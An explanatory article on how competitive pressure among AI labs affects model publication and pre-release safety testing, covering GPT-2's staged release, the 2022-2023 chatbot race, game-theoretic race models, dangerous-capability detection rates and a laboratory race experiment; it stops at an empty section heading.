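# Competitive pressure in machine learning and its effect on how AI labs publish and test their models

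## How AI labs published and tested models before the 2023 race

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train a program, called a model, on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. A few companies build the most capable models, and they compete for customers, staff, funding and prestige. Competitive pressure is the incentive to act sooner or differently because a rival may gain one of these first. After the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers and employees said this pressure was leading AI developers to release models sooner, test them less, publish less about them and take more extreme positions.

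Machine learning was an unusually open field before the 2023 race, but it had always moved quickly.

### Open publication and the race for priority

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, but they often first post a preprint, a manuscript that has not yet passed peer review, on a public server, where anyone can read it within days. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction about preprints. Nine regarded posting them as a norm of their community. Several used a preprint's date to prove that an idea was theirs. One recalled two very similar papers that appeared two days apart, and thought that either team would have lost its claim to novelty by waiting for formal publication. Another said that acceptance could take a year or more, by which time somebody else would usually have had the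 same idea.

These interviews took place after ChatGPT's release, and some participants blamed their strain on the recent surge in papers, so the interviews are weak evidence of how researchers felt in 2019. The incentive to publish first is older than ChatGPT. The leading computer science conferences accept few papers and select for novelty, so a result loses much of its value once another team has announced it.

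Shared code sped up the cycle further. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) attributes the field's rapid progress to the combination of shared data, shared code and public contests. Where all three are standard, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one part and post the result. Donoho also suggests that these practices, with the same investment, could have produced many of the same gains without deep learning, which usually gets the credit. That claim is hard to test, but sharing shortens the wait between one team's result and the next whether or not it is true. Conferences also encouraged sharing. In 2019 NeurIPS, the field's premier conference, introduced a code submission policy and a reproducibility checklist, both described in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre,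 2020).

The contests use benchmarks, each of which combines a defined task, a standard dataset with a portion held back for evaluation, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace this practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether the work it funded was making progress. Beating the "state of the art", the best score so far, has since become the main way to justify a new method. It also helps a paper pass peer review, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), even though record scores do not always reflect a real difference. The paper cites a review that found no significant difference between the top three models on one leaderboard. *Position* (2026), a critique of the whole system, adds that a model's rank can depend more on the choice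 of test set than on the merits of the method, and it cites complaints from as early as 2018 about the fixation on small gains.

Machine learning already rewarded being first, and outperforming rivals by margins that might mean little, years before anyone spoke of a chatbot race. A hurried paper in 2024 is therefore not by itself a sign of new pressure.

Companies also took part in this culture, but for somewhat different reasons from universities. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared papers and code from academic, industrial and mixed teams. Academics write code largely to produce publications, while companies can also make money from it. Purely academic studies dominated the sample, but mixed teams leaned towards industrial habits and had more success with both their papers and their code. Houssard also cites estimates that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates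 go straight into industry, and that companies produced all ten of the largest models in 2023. Much of the field's talent was therefore already working for companies when rivalry between chatbots began.

### What a lab decides at release

A lab with a finished model must decide whether, when and to whom to release it, which tests to run first, and how much information to disclose. It can keep the model for its own staff. It can also keep the model on its own computers and let others use it through a product or an interface that accepts requests from their programs. Or it can publish the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The lab can't recall open weights once others have copied them, whereas it can change or shut down a service it hosts.

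Staged release is a compromise in which a lab widens access to a model in steps and checks for harm before each one. It works only while the lab controls who has the model. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts the episode, says that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes years. That is a long time for a company with a competitor close behind.

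Pre-release testing means measuring a model's abilities, faults and dangers before outsiders can use it. Ordinary benchmarks cover only part of this. A lab cannot learn from a high reading comprehension score whether the model will help a fraudster, or whether a determined user can get around its safeguards. At release the developer usually issues a report on the tests, the known risks and the safeguards, called a system card or, at some companies, a model card.

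The developer writes this report about its own product, which is a weakness. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended outside audits during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who received early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access to the model over an unflattering finding.

### GPT-2 and the first attempt at restraint

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. It also set records on language benchmarks, scoring 70.7% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the previous best was 63.7%. AI researchers customarily released a model and its code after announcing it, but OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller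 version of GPT-2, and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave misuse as the reason for withholding the model. People might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. The company pointed to its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles in which it had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss a shared norm for what developers reveal and when. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

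In May 2019 OpenAI moved from refusing to release the full GPT-2 to releasing it in stages. The small February version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. Outside partners studied the models during this time. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model produce extremist propaganda. By November, however, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence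 of misuse. Readers also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, which made the company more willing to release it. OpenAI published a model card with the final release.

From the start, OpenAI based these decisions partly on what competitors could do. When it released the May version of GPT-2, it listed among its considerations how likely others were to replicate the model and how soon, and judged that many groups could already train something similar. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Withholding a model protects the public less if others can build it, which strengthens the case for release.

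Many machine learning researchers disliked how OpenAI handled the model. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had published a list of general dangers without rigorously assessing them. EFF worried more about the precedent. Companies already had commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, while the field's open culture put social pressure on them to share. EFF warned that if a respected lab made secrecy acceptable, the result could resemble an arms race between corporate giants.

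In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford University, disputed the safety argument for withholding the model. Zhang separated technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive, such as photo editing. He argued that society copes with deceptive tools by learning to distrust what they produce, which requires people to know the tools well. He was willing to accept a short delay with a fixed end date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended OpenAI on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

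Zhang's analogy is incomplete because public scepticism may blunt fake news but does little against cheap bulk spam. His practical objection was stronger, and others shared it. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought the delay was of little use because the model was so easy to copy, but saw value in the precedent.

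The software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed the precedent that year with similar staged approaches. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later found that policy specialists had mostly welcomed the experiment, but that the field had not agreed on firm norms. The staged release was also an easy test of restraint, because OpenAI did not yet sell access to its language models and so lost no customers by delaying the full release for nine months.

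### Google's caution and the events of 2022 and 2023

Google had developed much of the technology behind modern language models. In 2021 it announced LaMDA, a model that could hold a conversation, and warned that such a system could spread bias and false information. Google did not open LaMDA to the public as a general chatbot, but it let small groups try it, including several novelists who tested a writing assistant built on the model. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes a November 2022 interview in which Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, ruled out, for the time being, letting people produce text in bulk without controls, and did not consider it "responsible for us to be the people driving that."

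Four weeks after that interview, anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT for free. By the end of January 2023, Google had asked one of its AI teams to prioritize a response, according to an internal memo that CNBC obtained.

Google had commercial as well as ethical reasons for caution until a rival's product changed its commercial incentives. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and an analyst whom O'Brien interviewed pointed out that wrong answers are bad for a search engine. By contrast, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, sold workplace software that a writing assistant could plainly improve.

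The main events then followed quickly:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 6 February 2023: Google announces its chatbot, Bard.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft presents a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.

### Four claims and their rival explanations

The order of these events is consistent with competition having driven them, but does not prove it. Labs may have kept work secret because outsiders could misuse it. Training had also become so expensive that companies needed to earn the money back and protect what they had paid for. A research group that becomes a product business will work to launch dates and guard trade secrets even without a close competitor. This last explanation is the hardest to separate from competition, because a rival's success may be why the group turned to products,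 as Google's memo suggests.

Cost alone could lead a lab to release a model sooner, because an expensive model earns nothing until it launches. A product calendar or ordinary technical progress could have the same effect. Concern about misuse would normally delay a release, as it did with GPT-2. Competition is the better explanation when a company moved a launch after a rival's announcement, or when its managers named the rival as the reason. If the time between releases was already shrinking at the same rate before November 2022, the chatbot race cannot be the only cause.

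A shorter test period does not always mean less thorough testing, since labs automate their tests and reuse old ones. Even without competitive pressure, a lab may test less because testing is expensive and product teams are used to fixing faults after launch. A lab that withholds its results because they would help attackers can look, from outside, like one that ran few tests. Published reports therefore need to be checked against testers' accounts of how many days they had, which tests the lab dropped, and whether it dropped them as a competitor's launch approached.

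OpenAI cited safety when it withheld GPT-2, before it had a language product to protect, so secrecy cannot always be a response to commercial rivals. The best evidence of a lab's motive is what it withholds. In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less in general but share more safety research, and a lab that withholds work for safety reasons should still share its test results and safeguards. A lab that fears its rivals has most reason to hide the size of its models, their data and their training methods, all of which OpenAI left out of its report on GPT-4. Either motive could explain withholding training methods, because they can help both competitors and malicious users.

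The claim that positions have become more extreme concerns what people say about openness and the dangers of AI. Some people may have changed their minds because models became more capable. Others may have adopted the view that suits their employer. A company that spends heavily on training and sells access has reason to call open weights dangerous, while one that gives weights away has reason to call such fears exaggerated. Genuine worry about misuse can also look extreme to researchers used to open publication. The most useful evidence is a record of the same people's statements over several years, compared with changes in their employers' market position and in what models could do at the time.

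## What formal models of a development race predict

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of when rivalry would make labs cut testing, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The modellers assume what labs want and what they would lose by being careful, then calculate how such labs would behave. The models contain almost no data on real labs, but they are useful for identifying which facts would have to hold for competition to weaken testing.

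### Why a lab might cut testing

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, made the basic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start with a company that is certain to be first. Even that company would pay for some care, because buyers pay less for unsafe products, and accidents damage a company's reputation, bring lawsuits and invite regulation. But care takes money and time, because the company has to test the system, study its likely effects on society and sometimes delay or abandon it. The company will therefore spend on care only until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere.

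Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and the first to launch earns more than the second. Each company then has more reason to launch early, so it spends less on safety than it would without rivals. A company that cuts safety spending first improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, which gives its rivals a reason to cut too. Once all of them have cut, they are in roughly the same order as at the start, but their products are riskier. This is a collective action problem, because every company would be better off if all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less.

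A price war hurts the companies in it but benefits their customers, whereas a race that lowers safety also harms people outside the companies, who bear much of the damage. Even so, companies in a hurry do not always become careless. Askell and colleagues ask why drug makers, who also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make a dangerous drug very costly for its maker. In 2019 they judged these forces to be weaker for AI, because governments had written few rules for it, buyers could not easily judge a system's safety, and many of the people a system might harm would not be customers.

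### Two labs, with numbers

This example uses invented numbers. Two labs each choose between testing a model fully and cutting the tests short. Each cell gives Lab A's payoff first, then Lab B's.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **Lab A cuts testing** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A gets 10 more by cutting testing than by keeping it. If B tests, A gets 60 by cutting and 50 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 30 by cutting and 20 by testing. B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 30, although each would have got 50 if both had tested. Trust does not help, because a lab that is certain its rival will test still gains 10 by cutting.

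A fixed penalty for cutting testing changes the result if it is larger than 10. With a penalty of 15, a lab that cuts testing gets 45 if its rival tests and 15 if its rival also cuts it. A lab that tests gets 50 and 20 in the same two cases. Testing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither lab needs to trust the other.

Suppose instead that the penalty of 15 falls only on a lab that cuts while its rival tests. This could happen if customers noticed missing tests only when they had a careful competitor to compare. Against a rival that tests, a lab gets 45 by cutting and 50 by testing. Against a rival that cuts, no penalty applies, so it gets 30 by cutting and 20 by testing. Both labs testing and both labs cutting are now equilibria, meaning that neither lab would gain by changing its choice alone. Which equilibrium the labs reach depends on trust, because a lab does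 better by testing only if it puts the chance that its rival will test above two-thirds. Some companies' safety policies leave room for the same kind of conditional choice through a competitor clause, which lets them take rivals' models or safeguards into account.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, all of which appear in the example:

- High trust: each lab thinks it more likely that the other will test.
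- Shared upside: both gain more when both test (the 50s).
- Low exposure: a careful lab loses less when its rival cuts (the 20).
- Low advantage: a lab gains less by cutting while its rival tests (the 60).
- Shared downside: both do worse when both cut (the 30s).

Small changes in these payoffs can greatly reduce how much trust the labs need. With the conditional penalty in place, if the careful lab's payoff when its rival cuts testing rises from 20 to 28, the required confidence falls from 67% to about 29%. A large customer that bought only from labs that run full tests could raise the payoff in this way.

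Labs also face this choice repeatedly. Without any penalty, a lab that cuts testing gains 10 in that round, but if its rival responds by cutting in every later round, it loses 20 in each of them. Both labs can then keep testing as long as they value each round at more than a third of the one before. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-off examples make cooperation look harder than it is. They also acknowledge that a choice between testing and cutting is too simple. Labs can test to different degrees and may cut testing unintentionally. A lab may also be unable to tell whether its rival has kept an agreement.

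A shared danger can partly replace a penalty in discouraging firms from racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh analyse two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible equilibria, as with the conditional penalty.

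Their formula shows what "low" means. If racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety knowledge advances at 60% of full speed, firms that advance no faster than safety knowledge give up about 4 percentage points of profit growth a year. Restraint can then pay only if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of roughly 4% a year or more. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a danger that mostly threatened other people would not restrain them in the same way.

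### The number of teams, their enmity and what they know

Later work on AI races often starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford University technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that appeared in a journal in 2016. They assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that only the winner's conduct matters.

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The larger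 μ is, the more skill matters compared with willingness to take risks.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, where e is the teams' enmity. But lowering safety also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ / (e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. When s is below 1, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the level of safety.

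Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with μ = 2, where a team that drops every precaution can make up for half of the largest possible gap in capability.

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
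|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

In every row, danger rises with the number of teams, and less enmity never increases it. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more and teams know only their own capability. At μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

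The chance of disaster is lowest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, a result that surprised the modellers. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival must also cut safety to stay ahead. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another.

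Formal models disagree about whether labs take more care when they can see each other's progress, which matters for publication norms. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so knowing about a close rival can only tempt it to cut safety. Later models point the other way. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh let firms react to each other continuously, so a firm that can see its rival can respond when the rival breaks a promise.

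What a lab publishes also matters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers labs that share their research findings as well as how capable their models are. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added, so the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real publication falls well short of this, because labs publish findings late and keep some private, and because foreign rivals can read what is published. Publishing benchmark scores without methods shows rivals how close the race is but does little to remove the lead they are competing for.

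### When unsafe development spreads

Real labs may copy whatever has worked for others rather than calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) uses evolutionary game theory to study a population of developers who tend to imitate the most successful among them.

In one model, pairs of developers race through a fixed number of rounds towards a large prize, earning smaller sums along the way. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. It may also lose a round's income if caught. A developer may always play safe, never play safe, or start safe and then copy its opponent's last move.

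When the prize is near and much larger than the income from each round, the result depends on two thresholds for the chance of a setback. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize, and so do two unsafe ones, but the unsafe pair get it 1.5 times as fast and keep it only if they avoid a setback. A pair therefore does better by playing safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But safe developers also compete against unsafe ones, who take the whole prize, so safe play spreads only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would do better if all were safe, but unsafe play takes over.

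Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and leaves developers better off as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would reduce those gains. Above 78%, safe play spreads without regulation. Adding developers widens the middle range and removes the range in which safe play spreads by itself, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

If the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and so does the risk of being caught. Safe developers and those who copy their opponents then do best. Under some conditions they would be better off taking more risks, and Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage this. In their main model, however, a setback harms only the unsafe developer. A variant spreads the harm across the race, but welfare is still the developers' average payoff, so it would be unwise to apply the advice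 to a product that could injure the public.

Han and colleagues fix the length of the race in advance, although public distrust after an accident could lengthen it. Their model still makes the testable prediction that labs will cut more corners when they believe a decisive prize is close than when they are competing for ordinary sales. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how human participants behaved in such a race.

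### How competition could hide a danger

The race models treat a lab's care as a single quantity. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, examine in more detail what a lab learns from its tests. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. Evaluators report the highest level that any test has detected, so the AI system may be more dangerous than they report.

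Tests may be more sensitive at some levels of danger than at others. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−R), where R is the total sensitivity of the tests between that threshold and the model's true level, and e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718).

If the threshold is 5 and a model has reached 10, a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level gives a total of 2.5 and an 8% chance of missing the crossing. This matches the "just under 0.1" that Bova and colleagues report for their weaker set of tests. If evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the total falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. Tests four times as sensitive up to level 6, but just as weak above it, still have about a 10% chance of missing the crossing. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested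 range, the chance can exceed 80%.

Bova and colleagues argue that competition tends to produce this gap. A product that already has many users attracts more, so launching first is valuable, and labs treat a rival's expected release date as a deadline. This gives them a reason to keep testing short and predictable. Tests for the most serious dangers suffer most if they take longest to design. In a simulation where spending on new tests falls as pressure grows, the early tests work well for a while. Then the models become too advanced for them, and the estimates fall behind just after the danger threshold. A good record on earlier models could therefore be falsely reassuring. The problem continues after a release because evaluators soon have to prepare for the next model.

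The fall in spending is an assumption of the simulation, so it cannot be evidence that competition causes the fall. Bova and colleagues also leave out false alarms and say they cannot yet work out how sensitive real tests are from published evaluations. Their model does imply that extra days of testing help little if evaluators spend them repeating easy tests.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

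In most race models, safety work slows a lab down. This assumption is most plausible for work on rare and severe dangers. Weeks spent checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon bring in few new customers. But work that stops a chatbot from inventing facts also makes it a better product, so a lab would do much of it anyway.

A small delay can still matter a great deal if the winner takes the whole prize. In Han and colleagues' formulas, an unsafe developer that moves 10% faster takes over whenever the chance of a setback is below about 70%, even though both developers would be better off playing safe once that chance exceeds about 9%. Faster testing would narrow the speed gap but would not remove the problem as long as the winner took the whole prize.

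It is uncertain whether first place is worth that much. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, give reasons to think it is worth a lot. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so a company with many users can spread the cost. Early leaders can also secure scarce data, chips and staff. But Vipra and Korinek add that a leader must keep spending on deployment, marketing and distribution to hold its position.

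Latecomers also have advantages, since they can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulation. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of being first, and describe their own analysis as one of "more pessimistic scenarios". They also doubt that the race has a finish line. If companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead, they still face pressure to hurry when the gap between them is small, but a company that loses one round does not necessarily lose everything.

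The third assumption is that customers cannot judge how safe a model is. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot check. Customers may learn from failures after release, but that is a poor way to discover a catastrophic or irreversible danger. They can more easily notice frequent, visible faults, so competition may encourage labs to prevent those.

### When competition rewards reliability

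Economists have long argued that companies invest in safety when buyers can recognize it and will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies a version of this argument to a market where one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses that build products on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost and the damage to its reputation. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra training to make such errors rarer.

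An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs per sale, so it can sell more, taking some of those sales from its rivals. Because of this extra gain, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than they would to maximize the whole industry's profits. In the two-lab example, the business a careless lab loses would act like a fixed penalty. If careless testing always cost a lab more than 10 in lost sales, both labs would test without any regulator.

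The company that provides the model has a weaker incentive. It benefits from safer products only through the fees it negotiates with the agencies. Those fees do not capture the full value of its safety work, so it may spend too little. This is a serious qualification because the provider runs most pre-release tests on a new model. Tsoy also limits the analysis to errors such as toxic output and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Even if companies spend more on safety than the industry would prefer, that may still be too little to protect the public.

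Tsoy's result and the race models are compatible because competition can improve the reliability customers notice while weakening checks for less visible dangers. A lab under pressure could release a chatbot that makes fewer everyday mistakes but has had less testing for severe misuse. Evidence that products are becoming more reliable would therefore not show that labs are testing them more thoroughly for rare dangers.

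Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the number of competitors. Vipra and Korinek describe the risks of a concentrated market. A dominant company has less reason to improve quality because its customers have nowhere else to go, and if much of the economy depends on one model, a single fault can spread widely. A dominant company also has more money to lobby regulators and more resources to build powerful models quickly, so having fewer labs may not even slow development. However, a few developers are easier to monitor, and a responsible leader without close rivals could take more time. Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to new entrants and, much as they do with public utilities, hold the leading companies to safety standards, which would make safety depend less on the number of labs.

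### Conditions, but not measurements

Gan's main example follows three labs from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common rule on research. Gan took the 18 months, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a published scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capabilities research, then calculated how strong the competition for first place would have to be for them to choose that share. Because this intensity was calculated from an assumption rather than measured, the example cannot show that real labs compete so intensely.

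The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on the inputs. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. With a 25% chance, it closes 69%. Both figures also depend on removing the contest before dealing with the other cause, each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for its rivals. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce the assumed research share. Gan presents the numbers as illustrations rather than estimates.

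The older models have the same difficulty, because nobody has measured enmity between labs on a scale from 0 to 1, or how much faster a lab moves when it skips its tests. Askell and colleagues say it is an open question whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem at all, and how bad one would be. An investigator can use the models to decide what to look for, namely a large reward for being first, close rivals, care that takes time, and failures whose consequences fall on others. Even where all of these are present, a lab may have cut its tests for another reason. To blame competition, an investigator would need to know what the lab would have done without a rival, and in a model that is an assumption.

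## What people do in a laboratory version of the race

Experimenters can set the rules of a race and watch how people respond, whereas modellers assume the response. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built a game from the same family of models as *To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote. They recruited volunteers online, paid them according to their results, and recorded how often they chose speed over safety.

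### The rules of the game

The software paired participants at random, and each played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Whatever the rival did, a player who chose Unsafe earned 1.4 units more that round than they would have with Safe, and the rival earned 0.4 less. Players could see each other's previous moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

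A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round it had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. No round paid more than 2.4 units, so the prize mattered far more than the income along the way.

Unsafe moves also carried a private risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

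The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in units, if both players made the same kind of move throughout a race of average length.

| Cap on setback risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

*Calculated from the formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han.*

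Under the 10% cap, a player earns more by playing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. Under the higher caps, two Safe players earn much more than two Unsafe ones, but a player who expects the rival to play Unsafe still earns more by doing the same. The higher caps create the same incentives as the two-lab example with a conditional penalty, where the outcome depends on trust.

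### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before collecting data so that they could not choose them to fit the results. The data did not support these hypotheses. They expected participants to play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time on average under both.

Attitudes to risk did not predict how people played either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

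The researchers added the 10% cap later, after seeing the first results. Participants with this cap chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference from the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the three groups played on different dates and differed in where their members came from. South Africans made up 69% of the group with the 10% cap, 23% of the group with the 60% cap and 43% of the group with the 90% cap. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and allowed for partners' influence on each other, so it is unclear how much the size of the danger affected participants' choices.

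### Reacting to a rival

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a successful preregistered test, because researchers who examine many relationships will find some by chance. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round of each race onwards.

The best predictor of an Unsafe move was that the rival had just made one. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is about 0.61 in log-odds. This multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have about a 65% chance after seeing the rival choose it.

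That figure applies to players whose own last move was Safe. For those who had just played Unsafe, the estimated odds are about 2.7 times higher, although the difference could be due to chance. The preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, produces a smaller coefficient, 0.28, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). A coefficient of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. Some of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs who played Unsafe often throughout, rather than from players responding to their partner's latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution against reading the coefficients as cause and effect, because earlier rounds shaped both players' choices.

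The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, which would lower a 50% chance to 43%. This result is barely significant when the regression includes the player's first move of the race (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players whose own last move was Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

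The effect of position is hard to study because players can gain ground on a rival only by making Unsafe moves. A player who is one step ahead must have made two more Unsafe moves than the rival. Leaders have therefore taken more risks so far, and a regression has to separate the effect of being ahead from the risk-taking habit that put them there. An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

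### Four simple strategies

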